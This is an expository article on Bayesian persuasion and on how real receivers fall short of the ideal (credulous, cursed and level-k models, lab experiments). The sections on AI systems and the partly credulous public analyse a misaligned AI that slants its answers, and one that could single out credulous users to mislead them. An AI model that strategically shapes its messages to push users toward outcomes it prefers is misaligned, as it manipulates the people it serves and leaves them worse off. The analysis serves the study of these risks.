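# Whether people discount strategic senders as sophisticated Bayesian receivers would

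## What a sophisticated receiver knows and does

In economics and game theory, persuasion is an attempt by one party, the sender, to change the beliefs or actions of another, the receiver, by choosing what information to pass on. The sender might be a car dealer who knows whether a car is sound, talking to a buyer who doesn't, or an AI system that knows more about a drug than the person asking about it. The sender often wants something different from what the receiver wants, and the receiver usually has some sense of this. Most theories of persuasion assume that the receiver also knows the rule by which the sender chooses messages, and can therefore infer the facts from the message. Testing whether people do this in experiments and field studies requires a precise account of the ideal receiver to compare them with.

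### Bayes' rule for a message

Theorists call the fact that the receiver wants to know the state, written θ. Before any message arrives she gives each state a probability P(θ), her prior. The sender's signaling policy, σ(m|θ), is the probability that he sends message m when the state is θ. An honest dealer's policy sends "good" for good cars and "bad" for bad ones, while a dealer who praises everything sends "good" for both. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, set out the usual order of play. The sender publicly commits to a policy, sees the state, and draws a message as the policy prescribes. The receiver then updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her new belief, the posterior, is

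P(θ|m) = P(θ) σ(m|θ) / Σ P(θ′) σ(m|θ′),

where the sum runs over all states θ′ and gives the total probability of hearing m. The posterior is therefore proportional to P(θ)σ(m|θ). A message moves belief only so far as the sender is likelier to send it in one state than in another, and if he sends it equally often in every state, σ cancels and the posterior equals the prior. The literal content of the message appears nowhere in the formula. A sophisticated receiver, who knows or correctly infers σ, would learn as much from "blue" as from "guilty" if the sender used the two words in the same way. A credulous receiver goes by the literal content alone.

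### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict if she believes guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation, choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result.

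If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. His best design lies in between: it yields "guilty" for every guilty defendant and, with probability 3/7, for an innocent one. Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. All 30 draw the message "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge hears "guilty" 60 times, knows that it is true in half of those cases, and convicts at a posterior of exactly 0.5. In the other 40 cases she hears "innocent" and is certain of it. So she convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent, and knowing too that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. (At 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favor. He could secure a strict preference by shaving the 3/7 slightly.)

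Her beliefs still average to the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This holds for any policy, because P(m)P(θ|m) equals P(θ)σ(m|θ), and the probabilities σ(m|θ) add up to 1 across messages. So no policy can make a sophisticated judge more confident of guilt on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging requirement is the only limit Bayes' rule puts on the beliefs a sender can produce. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once her belief reaches 0.5. He raises her belief to exactly 0.5 in as many cases as he can. In the rest, it falls to zero and she acquits, as she would have at 0.3.

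The judge loses nothing by listening to the prosecutor. If she ignored him and always acquitted, she would be right in 70 cases of 100. When she listens, she is right in all 40 acquittals and in 30 of the 60 convictions, which is also 70. However, her 30 errors are now convictions of innocent defendants rather than acquittals of guilty ones. She weighs the two errors equally, but the defendants would not, and the guarantee that listening won't leave her worse off covers only her own payoff.

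The general argument is short. Whatever message arrives, the receiver could still take the action she would have taken without it. Choosing the best action message by message cannot, on average, do worse than sticking to one action throughout:

Σ P(m) max E[u(a,θ)|m] ≥ max E[u(a,θ)],

where u is her payoff, a her action, and each maximum runs over actions. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with separate proofs that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates in this way. A sender's message under a known policy is one kind of free information, however slanted the policy.

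A credulous judge convicts whenever she hears "guilty", so the prosecutor no longer needs an investigation. He says "guilty" every time, and she convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) points out that a judge aware of this policy would ignore the word and acquit on her prior. She would be right about 70.

Suppose more generally that the prosecutor always calls guilty defendants guilty, and calls innocent ones guilty with probability z. The credulous judge is then right with probability 1 − 0.7z. A judge who ignores the prosecutor is right with probability 0.7 for any z, and a judge who knows z is right with the higher of these two probabilities.

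| How often he calls the innocent "guilty" | Judge who knows the policy | Credulous judge | Judge who ignores him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (z = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 times in 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always (z = 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three judges score the same in the middle row. Credulity does no harm there because a policy tailored to a sophisticated judge amounts to a recommendation that she is willing to follow. Credulity lowers a judge's score when the prosecutor adapts to it, and blanket distrust lowers it in the top row. In the middle row, the sophisticated and credulous judges also hand down identical verdicts, so an experimenter who recorded only verdicts could not tell them apart. He would have to ask how likely they think guilt is. The sophisticated judge would answer 0.5 and the credulous judge would answer 1.

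### Proofs that an AI system's messages cannot harm its user

Theorists have begun to apply this model to AI systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses an account of harm in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. For messages, the natural comparison is with a user who decides from her prior alone. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) uses that benchmark. In its model, the state is a list of yes-or-no facts. The user wants to guess as many as possible correctly, and the AI system wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible, whatever the truth. She knows the prior and the system's policy. If the facts are independent of one another, then under the system's best policy she guesses exactly as many correctly, on average, as she would from her prior alone. If they are correlated, she can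 do better, but by at most half of that number. With a single fact and a prior of 0.3, the model gives the prosecutor example, including the 3/7.

A user who doesn't know the system's policy can do worse than if she ignored its answers. Suppose there are 100 independent facts, each true with probability 0.3. If she guesses "no" every time, she gets 70 right on average. If the system answers "yes" to everything and she believes it, she gets only 30 right on average. The general argument relies on her being able to ignore the answers, and she still can, but she follows them because she is wrong about the policy. Any proof built on that argument therefore applies only to users who know the policy, or who at least end up with the same beliefs as if they knew it.

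Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a more hopeful result for a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her aims. If some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to hers, competition among them can serve her about as well as one perfectly aligned system would. But their model assumes that she knows every system's conversation rule before she starts. In one of their results she acts less than optimally, but she still forms correct expectations from the conversation. They explain that she observes the rules "indirectly", through the product she is using and its past answers to her and to others, but this gives her much less than knowledge of σ. Simulations can build the assumption in. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) casts language models as prosecutor and judge and instructs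 the judge to update by Bayes' rule, although the paper's analysis does not depend on it.

A receiver who is unsure of the sender's policy can be better off than one who knows it. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), the judge estimates the prosecutor's policy from a sample. When she is slightly uncertain about it, the prosecutor reveals more than he would to a judge who knew it exactly, and she benefits. Even a receiver who knows the policy can make worse decisions after getting advice. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) consider a decision-maker who can run further checks, which take effort, after hearing an AI system's advice. In their example, a patient is low-risk, unsuited to the treatment, or severely ill, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Without advice, the clinician orders some tests. With an AI system that flags every severe case and no other, she stops testing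 and treats only the flagged patients, although a third of the rest would have gained a little from treatment. The quality of her final decisions falls by 17.6 percent, so her patients do worse, but she is still better off once she counts the effort saved, so the theorem holds in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers decision quality in this way when there are only two states.

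Other people may also react to the advice. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which an AI system with exactly the same objective as a defender privately tells her the truth. Her attacker expects her to be well informed and so switches tactics, which lowers her payoff from 3 to 2.

Philosophers have questioned the theorem itself. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that free evidence is not always worth gathering and using when the inquiry behind it is biased, even for someone who updates by the standard rule. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) deals with people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and favors decision theories that let them refuse free evidence. A user who cannot say how often a chatbot slants its answers plausibly holds such a range.

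### Announced policies, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

The prosecutor's 60 percent depends on commitment, meaning that he fixes his policy in advance, the judge sees it, and he keeps to it. Keeping to it is hard because he would rather say "guilty" whenever the defendant is innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where outside rules bind the sender. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enroll anyone. Collina and colleagues treat the release of an AI model with fixed weights as a similar commitment, though fixed weights may keep a policy in place without showing it to the user.

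Without commitment, the prosecutor's words are cheap talk, meaning costless messages that nobody can check and that do not bind him. If any message led the judge to convict, the prosecutor would send it in every case, so it would carry no information. Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that in equilibrium, where each side's behavior is a best reply to the other's, the only possible outcome is that the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

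Under verifiable disclosure, the prosecutor may withhold a fact but cannot misstate it. Suppose he always has proof of guilt or innocence, and the judge knows this. He will produce the proof whenever the defendant is guilty, so she can treat silence as a sign of innocence. This reasoning is known as unraveling, and it leads her to convict exactly the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

The prosecutor has the same motive in all three settings, but his claim of guilt warrants a belief of 0.5 under the announced policy, 0.3 in cheap talk and 1 when he has to prove it. A judge who knows only that he wants a conviction does not know which of these beliefs to hold. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) place all three settings in one model in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. They predict that commitment increases how much the receiver learns when she cannot verify messages and reduces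 it when she can. The example fits this prediction, since commitment raises the judge's information from none to partial in the first case and lowers it from complete to partial in the second.

### Against what should one measure a real receiver?

One benchmark is equilibrium, in which the sender also behaves as theory prescribes. Real senders often do not. In a laboratory experiment, Fréchette and colleagues found that some senders revealed more than theory predicts when messages were verifiable, and less when they were not. The receiver's best reply to senders' actual behavior is called the empirical best response, and it can call for more or less trust than equilibrium does. For example, if a prosecutor announces that he will call innocent defendants "guilty" three times in five, a judge who hears "guilty" should put the probability of guilt at only 0.42 and acquit, even though the same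 message would lead to a conviction in equilibrium.

Honest senders, by contrast, give a receiver reason to trust more. In the cheap-talk case, suppose that 70 percent of prosecutors tell the truth and the rest always say "guilty". The equilibrium judge, who ignores them all, is right 70 percent of the time, while a judge who convicts whenever the prosecutor says "guilty" is right 79 percent of the time. Trusting prosecutors is more accurate than ignoring them if more than four in seven are honest, and an observer who then called trust naive because equilibrium prescribes disbelief would be using the wrong benchmark.

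A receiver who takes a message at face value treats it as literally true. Discounting means moving one's belief less than face value would imply because of who sent the message and why. If 70 percent of prosecutors are honest, a judge who hears "guilty" should put the probability of guilt at 0.59, but one who takes the message at face value puts it at 1. The trusting judge can therefore choose the right action and still be much too sure of herself. Receivers can also discount too much, and only the empirical best response shows how much is right. It is generally the fairest of these standards for judging people, but it requires data on what senders did, which laboratory experiments record and field studies often have to estimate.

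### The steps of correction

For a receiver outside the textbook, correcting for a sender's policy takes several separate steps, and she can fail at any of them.

1. She has to notice that the sender wants something from her. The credulous judge never gets this far.
2. She needs the policy as well as the motive: how often this sender, or senders like him, would say the same thing if it were false.
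3. When the message arrives she has to invert the policy. A judge may know that the guilty always draw the message "guilty" and wrongly conclude that whoever draws it is guilty. Economists call a receiver cursed if she neglects, wholly or partly, the link between what a sender knows and what he says.
4. She has to treat silence and vagueness as messages too, and ask in which states a sender would choose them.
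5. Where nobody announces the policy, she has to learn it from outcomes. That requires finding out afterwards whether earlier messages were true, and a judge seldom learns whether the people she convicted were guilty.

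## Formal models of receivers who correct too little

Economists have built models that predict what a receiver will believe if she skips one of these steps. The models differ on whether she will believe too much or too little. For example, suppose half of a seller's products are good. He praises every good product and 60 percent of the bad ones, and he admits that the rest are bad. Out of 100 products, he praises 50 good ones and 30 bad ones, so a sophisticated buyer who hears praise puts the probability that the product is good at 50/80, or 0.625. If she hears an admission, she knows that the product is bad.

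### Credulous receivers

When the seller praises a product, a credulous buyer puts the probability that it is good at 1. She applies Bayes' rule as if the seller were honest, setting σ(praise|bad) to 0 when its true value is 0.6. She also believes the seller, correctly, when he says a product is bad.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive Audience and Communication Bias*, and Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk*, add such receivers to models of communication and ask what a sender does when he knows that some of his listeners are credulous. A simple version shows the logic. The state θ is now a number, such as the value of a company, and the sender wants everyone's estimate to be θ + b. A share c of his listeners is credulous and believes whatever figure m he names. The others know that he exaggerates by some amount k, so they subtract it and estimate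 m − k. If he minimizes the average squared distance between these estimates and θ + b, his best claim is

m = θ + b + (1 − c)k.

The sophisticated listeners have the right k only if this claim equals θ + k, which gives k = b/c.

Suppose the sender wants listeners' estimates to be 5 too high. If half of the listeners are credulous, he exaggerates by 10, and if a tenth are, he exaggerates by 50. He goes no further because the credulous already overshoot the estimate he wants them to have. The sophisticated subtract the exaggeration and learn the exact truth. If all listeners were sophisticated, a biased sender could not convey it to them by cheap talk, so the presence of credulous listeners makes his claims more informative for everyone else. The fewer credulous listeners there are, the larger the error each of them makes. The result requires that claims have no ceiling. If there is one, senders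 with high values all make claims just below it, and even sophisticated listeners cannot tell them apart.

### Cursed receivers

The word "cursed" comes from auctions. When an object is worth the same to every bidder but none knows how much, the winner often overpays because she overlooks that the others' lower bids reflect worse news about its value. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this "winner's curse" into a general model. Their cursed player correctly predicts how often others take each action, but underestimates how closely those actions depend on what the others know.

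Applied to messages, this means that the receiver knows P(m), the overall frequency of each message, and mixes it into the policy. In place of σ(m|θ) she uses

σ_χ(m|θ) = χP(m) + (1 − χ)σ(m|θ),

where χ runs from 0 (sophisticated) to 1 (fully cursed). If she puts this policy into Bayes' rule, the total probability of the message is still P(m), and her posterior works out as

P_χ(θ|m) = χP(θ) + (1 − χ)P(θ|m).

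A cursed buyer's belief is a weighted average of her prior and the correct posterior. The seller praises 80 percent of his products overall. A fully cursed buyer acts as if he praised good and bad products alike 80 percent of the time, so after praise she still gives the product a 0.5 chance of being good. A half-cursed buyer, with χ = 0.5, acts as if he praised 90 percent of good products and 70 percent of bad ones. She gives a praised product a 0.5625 chance of being good, and a product the seller admits is bad a 0.25 chance.

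Eyster and Rabin illustrate the harm with a used car priced at $1,000. With equal probability the car is a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a peach, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which it is. Buyer and seller announce at the same time whether they want to trade. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at $1,000, so a sophisticated buyer refuses. A cursed buyer believes that a car whose seller is willing to trade has a χ/2 chance of being a peach, and so values it at $1,500χ. If χ exceeds 2/3, she agrees to buy, and every car she gets is a lemon. Eyster and Rabin assume that she fails to think through how the seller uses what he knows, not that she thinks he is a fool.

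They compared the model with data from experiments on auctions, bilateral trade, voting and disclosure. Apart from one condition in one experiment, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than χ = 0, the standard theory, although they expected a more thorough search to turn up counterexamples. Much of this evidence comes from auctions and votes in which players decide before they see what the others have done, whereas the receiver of a message usually decides after hearing it.

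### Two opposite errors called "naive"

Economists use "naive" for both credulous and fully cursed receivers. The "naive audience" in Ottaviani and Squintani's title believes what it hears, while the "naive receivers" that Brandts and Holt (1993) proposed to explain a signaling experiment learn nothing from what they hear. After praise, the credulous buyer's confidence is 0.375 too high and the fully cursed buyer's is 0.125 too low. A warning to distrust the seller would help the credulous buyer but not the cursed one, who needs to take the seller's words more seriously, especially his admissions.

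An experimenter can tell the two errors apart by averaging beliefs over all messages. The credulous buyer's belief averages 0.8, since she believes praise completely and hears it 80 percent of the time. The half-cursed buyer's belief averages 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is the prior. A cursed buyer's average belief equals the prior for any χ and any policy, because her belief is a mixture of the prior and the Bayesian posterior, which also averages to the prior. A sender can therefore raise the average belief of a credulous receiver but not of a cursed one.

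Suppose the prosecutor in the standard example knows that his judge is half-cursed (χ = 1/2). She starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5, so the correct posterior has to reach 0.7 before her own belief reaches 0.5. He can therefore call innocent defendants "guilty" only 9 times in 49, compared with 3 times in 7 when the judge is sophisticated. Out of 100 defendants she convicts about 43, and about 87 of her verdicts are right, compared with 70 for the sophisticated judge. Her verdicts are more accurate because her error makes her harder to persuade, which forces the prosecutor to supply better evidence. But once χ exceeds 5/7, even conclusive proof of guilt leaves her belief below 0.5, so she acquits everyone and is right 70 times.

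Like a sophisticated receiver, a cursed receiver does no worse by listening to a message than by ignoring it. Let *a* be the action she picks after the message and *a*₀ the action she would have picked on her prior. Under her cursed belief, *a* is at least as good as *a*₀, but under the prior it cannot be better. Since her cursed belief is a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior, *a* must be at least as good as *a*₀ under the correct posterior. (If she is fully cursed, she takes *a*₀.) This protection can be weak, as in the used car example. It guarantees only that a cursed buyer does no worse than a buyer who ignores the seller's willingness to sell, and that buyer expects an average car worth $1,500, agrees to pay $1,000, and always gets a lemon.

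### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models start from a level-0 player, whose behavior the modeler stipulates, and assume that each higher level plays the best reply to the level below. In communication games, a common choice is an honest level-0 sender. The level-1 buyer then believes all praise and behaves like the credulous buyer. A level-2 seller, who expects to meet such buyers, praises everything. A level-3 buyer expects such sellers, so she learns nothing from praise and her belief stays at 0.5. If the modeler instead has the level-0 seller choose his words at random, even the level-1 buyer's belief stays at 0.5. The prediction depends heavily on the level-0 behavior the modeler chooses and on how many steps of reasoning people take.

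| Buyer | Share of good products she thinks he praises | Share of bad products she thinks he praises | Belief after praise | Belief after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 1 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Credulous, or level-1 with an honest level 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half-cursed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| Fully cursed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level-3 with an honest level 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |

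None of these level-k buyers arrives at 0.625. A buyer would if she thought that 40 percent of sellers were honest and 60 percent praised everything, because sellers would then praise 60 percent of bad products.

The level-3 buyer and the fully cursed buyer hold the same belief after praise for different reasons. The level-3 buyer applies Bayes' rule correctly but is wrong about the seller's policy. She expects praise every time, so the first admission she hears contradicts her theory, and the model doesn't specify what she believes then. The fully cursed buyer is right about how often the seller praises overall but doesn't connect praise to the quality of the product. Announcing the policy should therefore correct a level-k buyer's mistake, if she believes the announcement. It need not help a cursed buyer, because she can know the policy and still fail to connect praise to quality.

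### Does hearing the message remove the error?

Eyster and Rabin's model gives the same prediction whether players move at once or one after the other, as long as the strategies and payoffs are the same. Eyster and Rabin doubted this, since people who watch someone act seem more likely to ask why he did it. Two teams have since extended the model to games that unfold over time, and they disagree on this point. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, assume that players learn correctly from what they have observed and neglect only what they would learn from events they have to imagine. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, let players underreact to observed actions too.

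Cohen and Li illustrate the difference with a trading game that has three equally likely states. The players trade only if both accept. If they trade, player 2 pays player 1 three units in state 1 and one unit in state 2, and player 1 pays player 2 three units in state 3. Player 1 knows only whether the state is 3, and player 2 knows only whether it is 1. Player 1's best strategy is to accept in states 1 and 2 and decline in state 3.

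Suppose player 2 knows that the state is 2 or 3. If player 1 accepts, the state must be 2 and player 2 will lose a unit, so she should decline. When both decide at once, a fully cursed player 2 overlooks this. She thinks that player 1 accepts half the time in either state, so she sees a one-in-four chance of losing one unit and a one-in-four chance of winning three, for an expected gain of 0.5. She therefore accepts, and loses a unit whenever they trade.

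Now suppose player 1 decides first and player 2 sees his decision. His acceptance works like a message that the state is not 3. In Cohen and Li's model she understands this and declines. In the model of Fong and colleagues she still gives state 3 a probability of χ/2 after seeing him accept. She expects to gain 3χ/2 − (1 − χ/2), or 2χ − 1, so she accepts if χ is at least 1/2, exactly as she would if both decided at once. Cohen and Li point out in slides for *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* that level-k models can also produce trade in both versions. A level-1 player who thinks that the other accepts at random has no reason to infer anything from his acceptance, whether or not she sees it.

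After a buyer hears the seller praise a product, Cohen and Li's model puts the probability that it is good at 0.625 however cursed she is, while that of Fong and colleagues puts it at 0.5625 if she is half-cursed. In Cohen and Li's model, a cursed buyer goes wrong when she has to decide before hearing the seller. Suppose a good product is worth 1 to her, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is 0.55. If someone offers a fully cursed buyer a standing order to buy whatever the seller praises, she values a praised product at only 0.5 and declines. Once she has heard the praise, she values the same product at 0.625 and buys it.

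The models also differ in how listeners respond to repetition. In *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023) imagine a broadcaster who always tells the truth about a state that is good or bad with equal probability, and who announces "good" twice. Cohen and Li's listener is certain after the first announcement. A half-cursed listener in the model of Fong and colleagues applies the weighted average again after each announcement, starting from her latest belief. Her belief that the state is good rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, although the second announcement adds no information. With enough repetitions, she approaches certainty.

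Three experiments support Cohen and Li. In a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2014), the experimenters drew a red or blue ball, and each subject voted on its color alongside two computers that had seen it. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a known probability and red otherwise. The subject earned $2 if the majority was right. Her vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only with a blue ball, so she should always have voted blue. When everyone voted at once, 22 percent of subjects did so. When subjects saw the computers' votes first, 76 percent voted blue whenever the computers disagreed. This skill did not carry over when subjects switched to simultaneous voting after 90 rounds of voting after the computers, and the share who voted correctly fell by about 54 percentage points.

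Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021) found a similar gap among traders who could infer another trader's information from an asset's price. In cases where ignoring that information led to the wrong trade, traders who had to place an order before seeing the price made that mistake 37 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those who saw it first. In an auction experiment by Moser (2019), bidders learned whether they had bid more than their opponent and could then revise their bids. Depending on the information they started with, they raised 79 to 83 percent of bids that had not been higher and lowered 42 to 90 percent of those that had. Neither standard theory nor the original cursed equilibrium predicts any of these changes. According to Cohen and Li, the model of Fong and colleagues predicts no effect in the voting and trading experiments and does not cover the auction.

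Fong and colleagues draw support from signaling games, where the receiver has always seen the message before she acts. Brandts and Holt ran two such games, each with two equally likely types of sender, two messages and three possible responses. Standard theory predicts the same behavior in both. In the later rounds, 97 percent of first-type senders in the first game chose one message, and all first-type senders in the second game chose the other. Brandts and Holt's explanation was that receivers thought both types equally likely whatever message they saw, and so always gave the same response. Against that response, a first-type sender earns 45 instead of 30 by choosing as these senders did. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in the working paper of *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, show that their model produces this outcome in the first game if χ is at least 4/7. The model fits only partly, because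 it predicts that second-type senders would almost always choose the same message as first-type senders, and only a little over half did. These figures describe senders, so they are indirect evidence about what receivers believed.

On balance, the experiments favor Cohen and Li's main claim that people infer much more from what they have seen than from what they must imagine. But seeing did not always remove the error. In the voting experiment, about a quarter of subjects still failed after seeing the votes, although disagreement between the computers proved the ball was blue. In almost a fifth of the relevant trades, subjects still ignored a price they could see. Those failures look more like the slow updating that Fong and colleagues describe. An earlier version of Cohen and Li's model had a second parameter that allowed for some neglect of observed events.

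Cohen and Li's model is also awkward for studying persuasion, because a fully cursed sender can believe that the receiver will respond the same way whatever he says, which leaves him little reason to prefer one message to another. Cohen and Li suggest a variant in which players understand the effects of their own actions. Fong and colleagues add that merely giving the receiver's options different names after different messages can change the model's prediction.

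### A public that is partly credulous

Every sender so far has faced one kind of receiver, except the exaggerating sender, who faced two. Suppose the prosecutor addresses a public in which a share c is credulous and the rest are sophisticated. Each member has the judge's prior and payoffs and reaches her own verdict. The prosecutor announces a policy, can say only "guilty" or "innocent", and wants as many convictions as possible.

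If he uses his best policy for sophisticated listeners, everyone convicts whenever he says "guilty", and he gets 60 percent of all possible convictions, whatever c is. If he always says "guilty", only the credulous convict, so he gets a share c. If he says "guilty" more often than under the first policy but not always, the sophisticated stop convicting and he still misses some convictions from the credulous. A more honest policy than the first gets him fewer convictions from both groups. He therefore does better by always saying "guilty" when c exceeds 0.6.

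Below that threshold, the sophisticated majority protects the credulous minority, and everyone is right 70 percent of the time. Above it, the credulous are right only 30 percent of the time. A small increase in the share of credulous receivers can therefore lower average accuracy from 70 percent to 46 percent if it crosses the threshold.

The protection is fragile because it depends on the prosecutor having only one way to say "guilty". If he can also say "certainly guilty", he can use that phrase for every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones, and say "guilty" of everyone else. The credulous then hear an accusation every time and always convict. The sophisticated know how he uses the two phrases and convict only on "certainly guilty". His conviction rate rises to c + 0.6(1 − c), which is higher than under either earlier policy whenever the public contains both groups. The credulous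 are right only 30 percent of the time, however few they are. A sender who talks to people one at a time, as a chatbot does, could achieve the same result by working out who is credulous and using a different policy for each group.

A guarantee proved for Bayesian receivers, such as the one by Yachbes and Tardos for users of an AI system, still holds for some members of such a public. Sophisticated users who know the policy do no worse than they would by acting on their priors, and the same is true of cursed users. Credulous users can do worse. Even a sophisticated user may lose any further benefit the proof guarantees. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, she gains from correlated facts only because the system chooses its policy to persuade someone like her. If most users are credulous and the system has to use one policy for everyone, it may do best to answer "yes" to everything, and then she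 learns nothing. Applying such a proof to a whole user base would require knowing how many users are credulous and whether the system can identify them.

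## Experiments in which the sender's policy is announced

A cursed receiver can know a sender's policy and still fail to use it. The simplest test is therefore to show receivers the policy and see how they respond to a message. Several teams have run this test in the laboratory, using red and blue balls or cards in place of guilty and innocent defendants.

### An urn with one red ball

Fréchette and colleagues turned their model of commitment and verifiability into a game for 384 students at New York University. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses the ball's color, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the color. The receiver's prior for red is 1/3, so without further information she should guess blue. The sender moves sliders to set how often each color of ball produces the message "red", the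 message "blue" or an empty message. The receiver sees these settings and states her guess for each message she might get.

To vary commitment, the experimenters let some senders secretly revise their announced policy after learning the ball's color. The computer followed the announced policy with a probability that everyone knew (100, 80 or 20 percent) and otherwise followed the revised one. To vary verifiability, they barred half of the senders from calling a blue ball red or a red ball blue, though these senders could still stay silent. Subjects kept the same role for 25 rounds, with random rematching and full feedback, and the analysis uses the last ten rounds.

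In theory, a ban on lying makes no difference when the sender's policy is fully binding. A sender who can lie should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which brings the posterior probability of red to exactly 0.5. A sender who cannot lie can get the same result by staying silent about those balls.

To measure how much a policy reveals, Fréchette and colleagues calculate the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses of an ideal receiver who applies Bayes' rule. The correlation is 0 if she learns nothing useful and 1 if she always guesses right. Repeating the calculation with the real receivers' guesses shows how much their mistakes reduce the correlation.

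| Announced policy applies | Sender can lie | Theory | Real senders, ideal receiver | Real senders, real receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Always | No | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 80 percent of the time | Yes | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 80 percent of the time | No | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Receivers' mistakes lowered the correlation by 0.07 to 0.13 in every row. The large gap between senders who could lie and senders who could not existed before any receiver guessed. When the announced policy applied only 20 percent of the time, senders came close to the theory. The correlation with an ideal receiver was 0.00 if senders could lie and 0.90 if they could not, compared with predictions of 0 and 1.

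The correlation can understate how much senders who can lie reveal, because a policy that brings the posterior to 0.49 counts as revealing nothing. Fréchette and colleagues also compare the average posterior when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. In theory, the difference should be 0.25 under full commitment. It was 0.30 for senders who could lie and 0.69 for those who could not. Senders who could not lie therefore revealed far too much on both measures, while those who could lie revealed too little only when measured by the correlation.

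### Commitment blindness

Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which senders announce the policy they would follow if they could not commit. If such a sender can lie, he announces that he will always say "red", so his message carries no information. If he cannot lie, he announces that he will say "red" for red balls and nothing for blue ones, which reveals the color of every ball. The same mistake therefore makes messages less informative when senders can lie and more informative when they cannot. An aversion to lying could not explain this pattern, because it would make senders who can lie more informative.

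The evidence comes from the 80 percent treatments, where the same sender chose a policy before and after learning the color. When lying was possible, 30 percent of policies were commitment-blind and 46 percent were close to the theoretical optimum. When it was not, the figures were 33 and 23 percent. A statistical model that combines the main types of sender with random mistakes by senders and receivers reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap under full commitment. The experiment cannot show why the commitment-blind senders went wrong. They may have misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers, or copied into the first stage what they meant to do in the second.

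### How receivers used the policy

Receivers responded to the announced policy, and much more strongly when it was binding. When senders could lie, the share of receivers guessing red rose by 40 percentage points as the posterior implied by the announced policy went from below one half to above it. The increase was 6 points when the policy applied only 20 percent of the time. When senders could not lie, the two increases were 56 and 14 points. Receivers also responded to silence much as they did to the message "red" when both implied the same posterior.

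Under full commitment, a Bayesian receiver would always guess red when the posterior probability of red is above one half and never when it is below. The *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (2022), by Fréchette and colleagues, reports a simpler version of the experiment with 70 new subjects, full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the posterior was above one half and 11 percent of the time when it was below, so they erred far more often by resisting good evidence than by accepting weak evidence.

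Receivers differed widely around these averages. For each receiver, the researchers estimated the posterior at which she switched from guessing blue to guessing red. This threshold accounts for more than 80 percent of guesses for almost nine in ten receivers, and for all guesses for 46 percent of receivers. A quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of what a Bayesian would have shown on the same data, and a third were within 10. The rest were either skeptical, requiring more evidence than a Bayesian would, or gullible, requiring less.

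### Cards in envelopes and competing senders

Receivers did better when the policy was easier to read. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) gave each sender two red cards and three blue ones to place in red or blue envelopes. The computer picked one envelope at random. The receiver saw how the sender had filled all five envelopes and the color of the chosen one, then guessed the color of the card inside. If the chosen envelope was red, she only had to count the red and blue cards in red envelopes. The study used 144 students at the University of Arizona, 84 of them in a version with four possible policies and 80 paid rounds. Receivers guessed as the theory predicts in 91 percent of rounds.

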